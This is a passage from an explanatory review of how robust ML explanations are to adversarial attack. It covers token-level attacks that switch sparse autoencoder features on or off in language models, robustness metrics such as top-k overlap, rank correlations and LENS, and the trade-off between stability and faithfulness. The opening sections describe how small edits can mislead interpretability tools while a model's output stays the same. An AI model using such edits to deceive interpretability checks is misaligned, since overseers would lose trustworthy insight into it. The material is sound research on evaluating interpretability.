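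These are some of the successful edits to news headlines:

| Goal | Original | Altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the whole list | Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views | Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views | Overlap with the original falls from 100% to 24% |
| Imitate a headline about a runner | Federated sales decline in August | Federated defenses decline in August | Overlap with that headline rises from 27% to 61% |
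| Switch one feature off | Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent | Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Explanation | The feature falls from rank 8 to rank 3,006 |
| Switch on a feature from a baseball headline | Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut | Google shares estate up 18 in trading debut | The feature rises from rank 9,715 to rank 9 |

Attacks consistently failed to switch on features that Li and colleagues picked for having the lowest scores on a text, without checking that any other text activated them. Many were probably dead features, which no input activates. The targeted attacks avoided dead features because the features they tried to switch on were already active on the unrelated text.

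The overlap score exaggerates the damage in one respect. Because $k$ is fixed, a new feature that enters the top $k$ always pushes another one out, so some features counted as lost may still be active but ranked lower. In the earlier example with JumpReLU thresholds, all three features are active after the edit, but the overlap for $k=2$ is 50%. The experiments on single features avoid this problem because they count a feature as off only when its activation is zero.

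The 2025 version used only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and also let the attacker append up to three tokens. On the sentences about art and technology, this raised the overlap with the target by 69% to 75%. These must be relative increases, from about 31% to the mid-fifties, because adding 70 percentage points to the starting average would give more than 100%. When the attacker tried to switch features off, the attack succeeded on 82% to 91% of those that were off for the unrelated text, but on only 23% to 34% of those most active on the original text, which are the features that dominate an explanation.

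### Synonyms as a comparison

Some of the change comes from rewording alone. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, these versions shared 66% to 73% of their top features with the original, depending on the model and SAE tested. A harmless edit thus replaced about 30% of the top features, compared with 70% to 80% for the attack.

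None of the synonym edits switched a selected feature on or off. This comparison is uninformative about switching features on, because the optimised attack also failed on the same kind of feature. But it does show that a text's most active features usually stay active when a word is replaced with a synonym.

But unlike the control, the attack searches for the most damaging token and may use one with a completely different meaning. It's unclear how much of the damage comes from the search and how much any out-of-place word would cause in a short headline. Replacing "Depot" with a random word would separate these effects, much as random noise does for images.

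### Did the model itself change?

The SAE's only input is $h$, and identical activations always give identical features. So whenever the list of features changes, the activations have changed too, and the question is whether that change meaningfully affects what the model does.

Li and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations. Each probe detected the broad category of a dataset, such as whether an instruction was harmful or a headline was about business, with at least 90% accuracy on unaltered texts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, the attacks raised the share of missed detections by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. In each of the three models, the largest rise was for positive film reviews, where the property is more likely to depend on a single word.

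They conclude that the attacks leave the model's representation largely intact. The probes support this for the broad category, but each probe measures only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the activations could change a great deal in the others. A probe might still classify "Federated defenses decline in August" as a business headline, even though it is no longer about falling sales. "Defenses" is also a common word in sports reporting, so some of the new overlap with a sports headline may be correct. Likewise, `UITableView` is a name from computer code, so an SAE is correct to activate features for code in response to it.

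The 2025 version tested the output instead, using GPT-4.1-mini to compare the model's own summaries of the original and attacked texts. GPT-4.1-mini found no notable difference for 93% to 100% of the attacks. This test is closer to the requirement that the prediction stay the same. However, Li and colleagues had used the same kind of comparison to decide how many tokens the attacker could change, so the high agreement is partly a result of how they set up the attack. Neither version's attack objective includes a term that holds the output fixed.

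The most convincing examples involve features with clear labels on Neuronpedia. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio at a post, replacing "several times" with "Mesozoic times" switched this feature off at the word "hurled". The man still hurls the radio in the altered sentence, so a reader who relied on the label would be misled. But these are a few selected cases, and they don't show how often an attack hides a concept that is still in the text.

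### Why features drop out

No independent group seems to have repeated the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) cites it but studies how inserting an SAE affects the language model's own robustness. Other work from 2026 helps explain why the features are so easy to manipulate, though it mostly tests ordinary changes to the text.

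In a TopK SAE, whether a feature stays active when a text is paraphrased depends heavily on how close it is to the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this in GPT-2, a small older model. Among features nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. When they varied $k$ and the total number of features separately, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497, while the total number of features had little effect. The larger $k$ also made the SAE reconstruct activations more accurately, so an SAE that scores better on the usual measure can give less stable explanations.

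Competition for places can't be the whole reason, because the attack also worked on the Gemma models, whose JumpReLU features don't compete for a fixed number of places. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether features disappear when a description becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing any for "shovel". In 200 hand-made sequences with up to five adjectives in front of each noun, the list of features changed much more than the concept did.

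Ordinary rewording rarely does as much damage as the attack, at least to features with clear labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) didn't activate on at least half of the new texts. Human judges, who didn't know where the texts came from, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from texts that did. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts, so poor imitations can't explain most of the failures.

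Edit distance is also a poor predictor of how much the features will change. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) used 1,000 prompts to compare 27 SAEs on eight language models. In all 27, adding irrelevant context to a request or wrapping it in formatting shifted the features more than local edits to words or punctuation did. The shifts usually went in the same direction on new variants of the prompt. An analyst who compares the features of two prompts could therefore mistake a difference in formatting for a difference in content.

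### When the label was wrong to begin with

Some features encode wording rather than meaning, and these should stop activating when the wording changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that recur with those that don't when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start. The features that don't recur respond more often to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and less often to phrases and broader meanings.

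In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that earlier methods would label as "reasoning" because they are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 strongest candidates and inserted a few of the words that most activated each one into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, though these figures include weak effects. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the candidates.

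Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had resisted this test. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote ordinary text meant to activate each feature and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive. It found counterexamples for every feature. This is a demanding standard, since the model had up to ten rounds to find them, and Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread over many features. The counterexamples reveal a problem with the features' labels more than with the SAE. If a feature detects phrases such as "Let's break down", it works correctly when it activates on a recipe containing that phrase, and the mistake is to interpret the activation as "reasoning".

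### Attempts at repair

Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps a text's active features ranked above the closest competing features when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, the penalty raised the survival rate of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. It made little difference in Gemma 2 9B (0.639 with the penalty, 0.647 without), perhaps because fewer of that model's features were close to the cutoff.

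In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) instead replaced random tokens during SAE training, so that features would rely less on words that tend to occur together. They report better results on unfamiliar data. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) changed the language model rather than the SAE. After adversarial training, GPT-2 used 26% fewer features to work out which person in a sentence receives something, and SAEs reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error. A shorter list of features is easier to read but not necessarily harder to manipulate. None of these repairs has yet been tested against an attack that searches for the most damaging token.

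## How is the robustness of explanations measured?

Researchers measure robustness by scoring how similar a model's explanations are before and after an attack. Different measures can give very different results for the same attack. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows an attacked photograph of a windflower in which only 0.1% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, so by this measure almost nothing was left of the original explanation. But Kendall's rank correlation between the two explanations was 0.26, which means that most pairs of pixels were still ranked in their original order.

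### Scores based on ranks

Ghorbani and colleagues used top-$k$ intersection because people often care only about the most important features, and Spearman's correlation because it covers the whole ranking. Many later papers add Kendall's correlation. Let $S_k$ and $T_k$ be the sets of top $k$ features before and after the attack, $r_i$ and $r_i'$ the ranks of feature $i$, and $n$ the number of features. If there are no ties, the scores are

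$$\frac{|S_k\cap T_k|}{k},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i(r_i-r_i')^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(E_i-E_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(E_i'-E_j').$$

Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ are both 1 if the order of the features stays the same and −1 if it reverses. Spearman's $\rho$ squares the distance that each feature moves, so one feature that moves ten places counts as much as a hundred that move one place each. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* describes $\tau$ in words as the proportion of pairs that stay aligned, but its formula also subtracts the share that swap. The proportion and $\tau$ are easy to confuse, but if two thirds of the pairs keep their order, $\tau$ is only 0.33.

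Rank correlations give unimportant features as much weight as important ones. The windflower photograph has 16,384 pixels, so about 94% of them are outside the top 1,000, and the order of those pixels largely determines $\tau$.

Ties can also inflate a correlation. *A Note about* (2018) found that setting the same half of the entries to zero in two random positive vectors raises their Spearman correlation above 0.8, even though the other entries are unrelated. Integrated gradients with a black baseline creates such ties because it gives every black pixel an importance of exactly zero. The paper recommends comparing only the pixels that differ from the baseline.

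### Scores based on values

The cosine and Pearson distances that an attacker can maximise also give two similarity scores, cosine similarity ($1-D_{\cos}$) and Pearson's correlation ($1-2D_{\text{corr}}$). Unlike rank-based scores, they depend mostly on the pixels with large values. Pearson's correlation is unreliable for nearly flat maps. For example, the maps $(0.34,\,0.33,\,0.33)$ and $(0.33,\,0.33,\,0.34)$ are almost identical and have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, but their Pearson correlation is −0.5.

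The shift of the centre of mass, which the mass-centre attack maximises, is measured in pixels, so a shift of 10 pixels is proportionally larger on a small image than on a large one.

Structural similarity (SSIM) can compare two heatmaps as well as two photographs. For a pair of matching windows $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

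where $\mu$ is a window's average, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two. The final score is the average over all windows. The constants prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. But the values of a map that sums to one over a whole photograph are so small that the constants swamp everything else, and almost any two maps get a score near 1. Researchers therefore need to rescale the maps before computing SSIM.

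### One reordering, several verdicts

Suppose four features in a row have the importance order A, B, C, D, and an attack changes it to B, A, D, C. Four of the six pairs keep their order and two swap, so $\tau=(4-2)/6=0.33$. The table gives the scores for two versions of this attack. In the even version, the importances of A, B, C and D change from $(0.40,\,0.35,\,0.15,\,0.10)$ to $(0.35,\,0.40,\,0.10,\,0.15)$. In the concentrated version, they change from $(0.90,\,0.05,\,0.03,\,0.02)$ to $(0.05,\,0.90,\,0.02,\,0.03)$.

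| Score | Even | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 intersection | 0% | 0% |
| Top-2 intersection | 100% | 100% |
| Top-3 intersection | 67% | 67% |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Shift of the centre of mass | 0.10 places | 0.86 places |

The rank-based scores are the same for both attacks, although the first barely changes the explanation and the second moves nearly all the importance to another feature. Top-$k$ intersection ranges from 0% to 100% depending on $k$, so several values are worth reporting. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports it for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, though it compares explanations from different trained models rather than attacked inputs.

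The measures show similar disagreements on real maps. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) attacked integrated gradients on an undefended model, with and without averaging the maps over noisy copies of the input. Averaging raised the top-$k$ intersection only from 47% to 53%, but more than doubled Kendall's correlation, from 0.17 to 0.38.

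The usual score for attacks on concepts is the success rate, which is the share of targeted concepts that cross the threshold between present and absent while the predicted class stays the same. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts the same as a drop from 0.99 to 0.01. Attempts that change the class should count as failures, because leaving them out would make the attack look more reliable than it is.

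### Maps that shift by one pixel

Suppose the 100 most important pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide, and an attack moves the line one pixel to the right. The two heatmaps look the same to a person, but their top-100 intersection is zero. If the rest of each heatmap is blank, their cosine similarity is zero too.

The lenient count that Kamath and colleagues used in their noise test allows for such shifts. It is one of several locality-sensitive scores that they propose and call LENS. Let $N_w(S)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ pixels of some member of $S$, both horizontally and vertically. The two main scores are

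$$\text{LENS-precision}=\frac{|S_k\cap N_w(T_k)|}{k},\qquad \text{LENS-recall}=\frac{|T_k\cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}.$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w=0$, both equal the ordinary top-$k$ intersection. In the line example, both are 100% with $w=1$. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's importance with the average over its window.

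Precision and recall can differ considerably, so it is best to report both. For one attacked flower photograph, the ordinary intersection was 14%, while precision with $w=2$ was 62% and recall was 40%. If an attack scatters the new top pixels thinly over the image, most original top pixels will have a new one nearby, so precision will be high even though much of the new map highlights the wrong places.

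These scores also need a comparison with chance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, precision with $w=1$ stayed above 90% after the top-$k$ attack, more than twice the ordinary intersection. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly causes small local shifts. But an unrelated map could also score well here, at about 67%, as it could with the lenient count on ImageNet.

A variant that requires the top pixels to be spread out has the same problem. It raised the recall for the flower photograph to 95%, but 1,000 windows of 5 by 5 pixels can cover up to 25,000 pixels, and the photograph has only 16,384.

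Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare the original map of a flower photograph with a noisy or attacked one, without telling them which was which. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-$k$ intersection. But they counted an answer as agreeing with LENS even if the participant saw a difference, as long as both maps seemed related to the flower or the participant preferred the altered one. The survey is therefore better evidence that altered maps often look plausible than that they look unchanged.

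The attacks in these tests were not designed to lower LENS scores. Kamath and colleagues tried an attack that was, but it was weaker than the original attack as measured by both LENS-precision and ordinary intersection. They suggest that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. A high LENS score may therefore partly reflect the lack of a strong attack designed to lower it.

### Allowing for changes in the model's behaviour

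An explanation should change if the model starts using different evidence, even if its prediction stays the same. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore divide the change in the explanation by a change in something else:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\lVert\big(E(x')-E(x)\big)/E(x)\big\rVert}{\max(\Delta,\,c)}.$$

The division in the numerator is feature by feature, and the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. $\Delta$ is the relative change in the input for relative input stability, the relative change in the model's internal activations for relative representation stability, and the change in the model's raw scores for relative output stability. Despite the names, higher values mean a less stable explanation.

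Suppose an attack changes the input by 1%, the explanation by 20%, the activations by 40% and the raw score by 0.001. Dividing the change in the explanation by each of the other changes gives a relative input stability of 20, a relative representation stability of 0.5 and a relative output stability of 200. The explanation looks unstable compared with the input or output, but it changed less than the activations did. Because an attacker keeps the output fixed, relative output stability will nearly always make an attack look severe.

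Dividing by each feature's original importance exaggerates small changes when that importance is close to zero. If a pixel's importance goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, that counts as a 9,900% change, although the pixel hardly mattered before or after.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also want to separate the explanation method's weaknesses from the model's. They measure the average distance between the original input's explanation map and the maps of similar inputs. An input counts as similar if it is close to the original and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same raw score. They train a small image generator for each test image to produce these inputs. On three image datasets, their score ranked explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained models, while an existing sensitivity score did not. For example, the existing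 score placed integrated gradients last on a well-trained CIFAR-10 model and fourth on a poorly trained one.

A consistent ranking may still be wrong. Their definition doesn't put the maps on a common scale, so a method that produces larger values could rank as less robust on every model. They also let the raw score change by up to 5, which can multiply the odds between two classes by about 150, so the model may not have treated the inputs as very similar.

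### Average case and worst case

Many papers that present a new explanation method test it with random noise instead of an attack. The most common score is maximum sensitivity, which *DocXEval* (2026) defines as

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert E(y)-E(x)\rVert.$$

*DocXEval*, a study of models that read documents, estimates maximum sensitivity by adding random noise several times and keeping the largest change, which may be smaller than the true worst case. Average sensitivity is the mean change over the same noisy inputs. *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten random draws and states that the result is not an exact worst-case bound.

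Random sampling can greatly underestimate the worst-case change in a map. Suppose a map is sensitive to only one of the 150,528 directions in which a colour photograph can change. A random perturbation typically has only about 1/388 of its length in that direction. The best of ten random draws would reach about 0.5% of the worst-case change, and the best of 50 about 0.6%, so taking more samples barely helps. Real networks have many sensitive directions, so random noise changes their maps far more than this, but the calculation shows why random sampling can't replace a search for the worst case.

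Average sensitivity is the right measure of robustness to camera noise or image compression. Against an attacker, the largest change in the explanation that any allowed perturbation can cause matters more, and Wang and Kong define robustness this way. An attack gives only a lower bound on that change, so ruling out a larger one requires a mathematical certificate.

### A sound protocol

A convincing test of robustness against attack would include these steps:

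1. Use inputs that the model classifies correctly. A comparison between models should use inputs that all of them get right, since otherwise each model is tested on different images.
2. Check that every perturbed input keeps its class, including those with random noise. Kiourti and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of an image, and the model misclassified about half of them when the noise ranged from −0.05 to 0.05. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%.
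3. Measure the effect of random noise with the same budget and the same score, using several draws. The draw can matter: when Kamath and colleagues added a single random pattern to every MNIST image, 59% of the top pixels stayed in place, compared with 75% for separate noise.
4. Test several budgets and show the whole curve. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* uses budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and reports the area under the curve. The area is convenient, but it can hide the fact that one method is better at small budgets and another at large ones.
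5. Attack with several objectives and keep the most damaging result for each input. As the gap attack showed, a model can look almost immune to one objective and still be vulnerable to another.
6. Run the attack until more steps and new starting points no longer make it stronger.
7. Report the spread as well as the average. The standard deviation shows how much inputs differ, while a confidence interval shows how precisely the study measured the average. With 100 images and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval is about 0.04 on either side.

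Few studies follow all of these steps. The last one takes almost no effort, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows why it is useful. It reports a maximum sensitivity of 1.45 (interval 1.37 to 1.54) for the plain gradient and 1.20 (interval 1.15 to 1.26) for integrated gradients. Since the intervals don't overlap, the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of images.

### An attack used as a test in 2026

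Researchers now use attacks on explanations to test new explanation methods. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) presents a method called Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which calculates how much each location in one layer contributes to each location in the next and traces these contributions back to the pixels.

They tested SRD with Dombrowski and colleagues' targeted attack on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16 and changing each colour value by at most 8. They compared the maps from before and after the attack using SSIM and Pearson's correlation. SRD scored higher on both than the plain gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LRP. In one example, only SRD's map still highlighted a goldfish after the attack.

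This is a better test than random noise, but it has some weaknesses. The final weights in SRD make its map specific to a class. Kim, Han and Kwak set these weights to 1 during the attack because other explanation methods can supply them, which would have confused the comparison. They therefore attacked a simplified map, and the class-specific map that a user would see may be easier to manipulate.

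They also used one learning rate for all methods, although Dombrowski and colleagues had used a range of rates. If this rate is a poor choice for attacking SRD, the attack will look weak. It is also unclear which pixel scale the stopping rule uses. The attack stops when the mean squared change reaches 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the rule would never take effect, because changing every value by the full 8 levels gives only 0.00098. If they applied the rule to rescaled images, the attack may have stopped after a typical change of only about 2 levels.

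In a separate test with random noise, where lower scores are better, SRD's result depended strongly on the map's resolution. At full resolution, SRD scored 0.099 on VGG-16, practically the same as guided backpropagation at 0.100. With a coarse 7 by 7 map, it scored 0.595, much worse than the plain gradient's 0.181.

### Results that cannot be set side by side

Two papers can report the same score, such as maximum sensitivity, but measure different things. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) adds noise of up to 0.1, takes 50 samples and records the largest change in any pixel's importance. *FRInGe* adds noise of up to 0.02, takes ten samples, measures the Euclidean distance between the explanation maps and divides it by the size of the noise. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that division keeps the score below about 0.45 even if the map reverses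 completely. *Playing the network backward* reports values above 1, which would be impossible on that scale.

Such differences may explain why papers disagree about SmoothGrad. In *Playing the network backward*, SmoothGrad's maximum sensitivity is about half that of the plain gradient. Agarwal and colleagues found it to be the most stable method they tested on tables of personal data. But in the noise test by Kim, Han and Kwak, it scored about the same as the plain gradient on both networks.

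Results on text and images are hard to compare as well. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) replaces negative Spearman correlations with zero before averaging. If one text has a correlation of 0.6 and another −0.6, the average becomes 0.3 instead of 0, which makes the attack look weaker. The same paper measures the overlap of the top 50% of words, and two unrelated explanations would share half of those by chance. The chance level is much lower for most images:

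| Source | Data | Features compared | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 of 51,529 | 2% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Flower photographs | 1,000 of 16,384 | 6% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Traffic signs | 100 of 1,024 | 10% |
| Kamath and colleagues | MNIST digits | 100 of 784 | 13% |
| *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations* | Texts | 50% of the words | 50% |

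An overlap of 50% would thus mean a well-preserved map for a photograph but unrelated explanations for a text. Subtracting the chance level from the overlap and dividing by one minus the chance level would put these results on a common scale, though it would not correct for differences in the attacks or models.

Even within one study, a single ranking of explanation methods can be unfair. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) point out that methods have different goals. The gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each feature, while gradient × input shows how much each feature contributed to this output. In a linear model, an attack changes the contributions but not the sensitivities, so the gradient would get a perfect robustness score and gradient × input a worse one, although both are correct.

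The word "stability" causes further confusion. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if the model's prediction rarely changes when a few more features are added to those in the explanation. This measures whether the explanation's features are enough to support the prediction. High stability in this sense doesn't mean the explanation would stay the same if the input were attacked.

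## Does a changed explanation mean a wrong one?

A changed explanation is not necessarily wrong. If the attack changes which pixels the network responds to, an accurate heatmap has to change too. A gradient map computed on an attacked image is the true gradient at that image, so the explanation method has worked correctly both before and after the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own results, and attribute the change to the network's fragility rather than to a fault in the method.

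In the two-feature model $f=x_1x_2$, the attack moved the input from $(1.0,\,0.9)$ to $(0.9,\,1.0)$, and feature 1 replaced feature 2 at the top of the ranking. At the attacked input, raising feature 1 by 0.01 adds 0.0100 to the output, while raising feature 2 by the same amount adds only 0.0090, so the new ranking is correct there.

### The same label for different reasons

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, extend the objection to all attacks that require only that the label stay the same. They consider this a weak constraint because a model that reasoned at random would still give the same label half the time in a two-class task.

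Researchers tested whether a model's reasoning can change while its prediction stays the same. To see the reasoning without relying on an attribution method, they built a classifier in two parts. One part selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and the other uses only those words to predict whether the review is positive. They then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a new selection that shared no words with the original. With 20% replaced, this rose to 50.5%. They counted a word and the synonym that replaced it as the same word, so the replacements themselves don't explain the difference.

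This shows that a model can give the same answer for different reasons, but that may happen less easily in ordinary classifiers. A model that selects words either uses a word or ignores it, so a small shift can swap one word for another, whereas most networks use every word to some degree.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found that image classifiers can reach the same prediction through different internal channels when the input changes. They restored the pixels of a blanked-out image in an order optimised to bring back the original prediction, and scored how well this worked. When they switched off the channels that had supported the prediction on the full image, 79% to 82% of the score remained, so the network was mostly using other channels. But these images were heavily masked, so the result doesn't show how often a small perturbation has this effect.

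A change too small to see can contain enough evidence for a prediction. Wang and Wang took an untrained VGG-16 network, which classified 0.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and perturbed the photographs to raise its accuracy. It then classified 99.96% correctly, although the photographs looked the same to people. A heatmap that did not highlight the visible object in such a photograph could therefore be faithful.

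### What users take an explanation to mean

Few users want to know the gradient at one exact set of pixel values. Ghorbani and colleagues note that people in medicine and finance often read a heatmap causally, for example as showing that a tumour is malignant because of the highlighted section. A doctor might then look for similar features in other patients. This reading treats the heatmap as a claim about all images of that kind, and the claim fails if an invisible change moves the highlight elsewhere, even though the gradient was correct both times.

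On this reading, the original explanation was already wrong. The claim "Feature 2 matters more for inputs like this one" is false even without an attacker, because the ranking reverses for some inputs within 0.1 of the original. The attack reveals an error that a doctor could not have found from a single heatmap.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help people find faithful ones. This is plausible for explanations that already describe the model accurately, but an explanation can also be robust and wrong.

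The objection has a weakness, because a correct gradient can show that tiny changes to the input now have different effects even when the model still relies on the same features. In the two-feature model, setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 0.90 to 0 both before and after the attack, so the features are equally important in both cases when importance is measured by removal.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make this dependence precise. They define infidelity as an explanation's error in predicting how a chosen set of input changes affects the output, so the best explanation depends on the changes chosen. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. When features are removed one at a time, the best explanation is the drop in output that each removal causes, divided by the feature's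 value. A map can therefore be right about small changes and misleading about large ones.

Removing the highlighted features and watching the prediction does not settle whether a new explanation is right. Ju and colleagues found that any of three attribution methods for text could come out best, depending on whether they deleted words, replaced them with likely alternatives or substituted a padding symbol. In a similar test on images, Wang and Wang found that masking random pixels degraded the classifier's performance faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This is probably because scattered holes make an image look unlike anything in the training data.

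### Three attacks judged both ways

An attacked gradient map is correct if read as describing one exact image, but misleading if read as describing similar images too. Two other attacks produce explanations that are wrong either way.

When an attacker tampers with the examples that define a CAV, the network and the zebra photographs stay the same, so nobody can defend the new explanation by saying that the model now treats zebras differently. In the worked example, the sensitivity went from 1 to −0.5 although the class gradient stayed the same. The arithmetic is right, since a step along the new vector does lower the zebra score. But the label "stripes" is now wrong, because the vector no longer represents how the network responds to ordinary striped images. If the original examples represented stripes well, the new explanation is false about the photographs it describes.

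If an attack removes "black wing" from the explanation for a bird whose wing is still black, a concept score judged against a human label is also wrong on either reading. The score is then wrong about the bird, but it may still describe the model correctly.

We can't tell whether an explanation is right about the model by comparing it with a human label. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful explanation of those answers might give the question little importance, and an annotator would mark that as a mistake.

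Wang and Wang built an even clearer case with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which each pixel's contribution can be calculated exactly. They changed the weights so that the top left pixel contributed most to every class. This raised all the class scores equally, so the accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the share of images whose most important pixel lay within the box around the digit fell from 100% to 0%, even though the explanation was exactly right about the model before and after the change.

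### A constant explanation never moves

If any change counted as an error, the best explanation would be one that never changes. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image and every model would have a maximum sensitivity of zero and a top-$k$ intersection of 100%. Yeh and colleagues prove that a constant explanation is optimal for sensitivity, but call it vacuous.

Requiring the explanation to differ between images doesn't solve the problem. An edge detector's output differs for each image and changes little under small perturbations, but it doesn't use the model at all. Wang and Wang point out that it can even score well against human annotations, because edges tend to lie on objects. A stability score therefore means little without a measure of faithfulness.

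### What stability costs

Stability and faithfulness sometimes conflict, but not always. For example, a model with one input and the output $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(20x)$ rises overall, with small ripples. Its gradient, $1+2\cos(20x)$, is 3 at $x=0$ and −1 at $x=0.157$, so a small change to the input can reverse the sign of a gradient explanation. Averaging the gradient over one full ripple gives exactly 1 everywhere.

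The averaged explanation is perfectly stable, and for large changes in $x$ it is also more faithful than the plain gradient. Lowering $x$ from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 1.09, where the averaged gradient predicts 1 and the plain gradient predicts 3. For tiny changes, the plain gradient is more faithful. Lowering $x$ by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.030, which the plain gradient predicts almost exactly, while the averaged gradient predicts 0.010.

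This helps explain why studies seem to disagree. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their tests. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and report supporting evidence from six explanation methods and four types of network. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* also derives a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of heatmaps, using a quadratic approximation of the model.

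Smoothing can hide real differences between models. *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) compares gradient maps from an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. The maps differ, but several methods for removing noise made them look about 1.5 times more similar.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that smoothed maps explain a smoother stand-in for the model. They estimate this "explanation gap" by measuring how much a method changes the map's average graininess. For ResNet-50, the gap was 0.130 for Grad-CAM, 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.010 for integrated gradients (all multiplied by 10,000). The plain gradient scores zero by definition, so anyone who thinks it is the wrong thing to measure has little reason to accept this ranking. The measure also compares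 only graininess, so two maps that highlight different objects could have no gap between them.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes that faithfulness and stability need not trade off, because adversarially retraining the model can improve both. Tan and Tian likewise argue that a robust model gives robust explanations "for free".

Retraining doesn't always improve every measure of stability. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made gradient maps more stable under input noise, but less stable relative to changes in the model's output. On CIFAR-10, relative output stability, where higher is worse, rose from 2.33 to 2.55. This may not mean the maps became worse, because the score also rises if the retrained model's output changes less. Accuracy also fell from 90.9% to 80.5%.

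### Unfaithful before any attack

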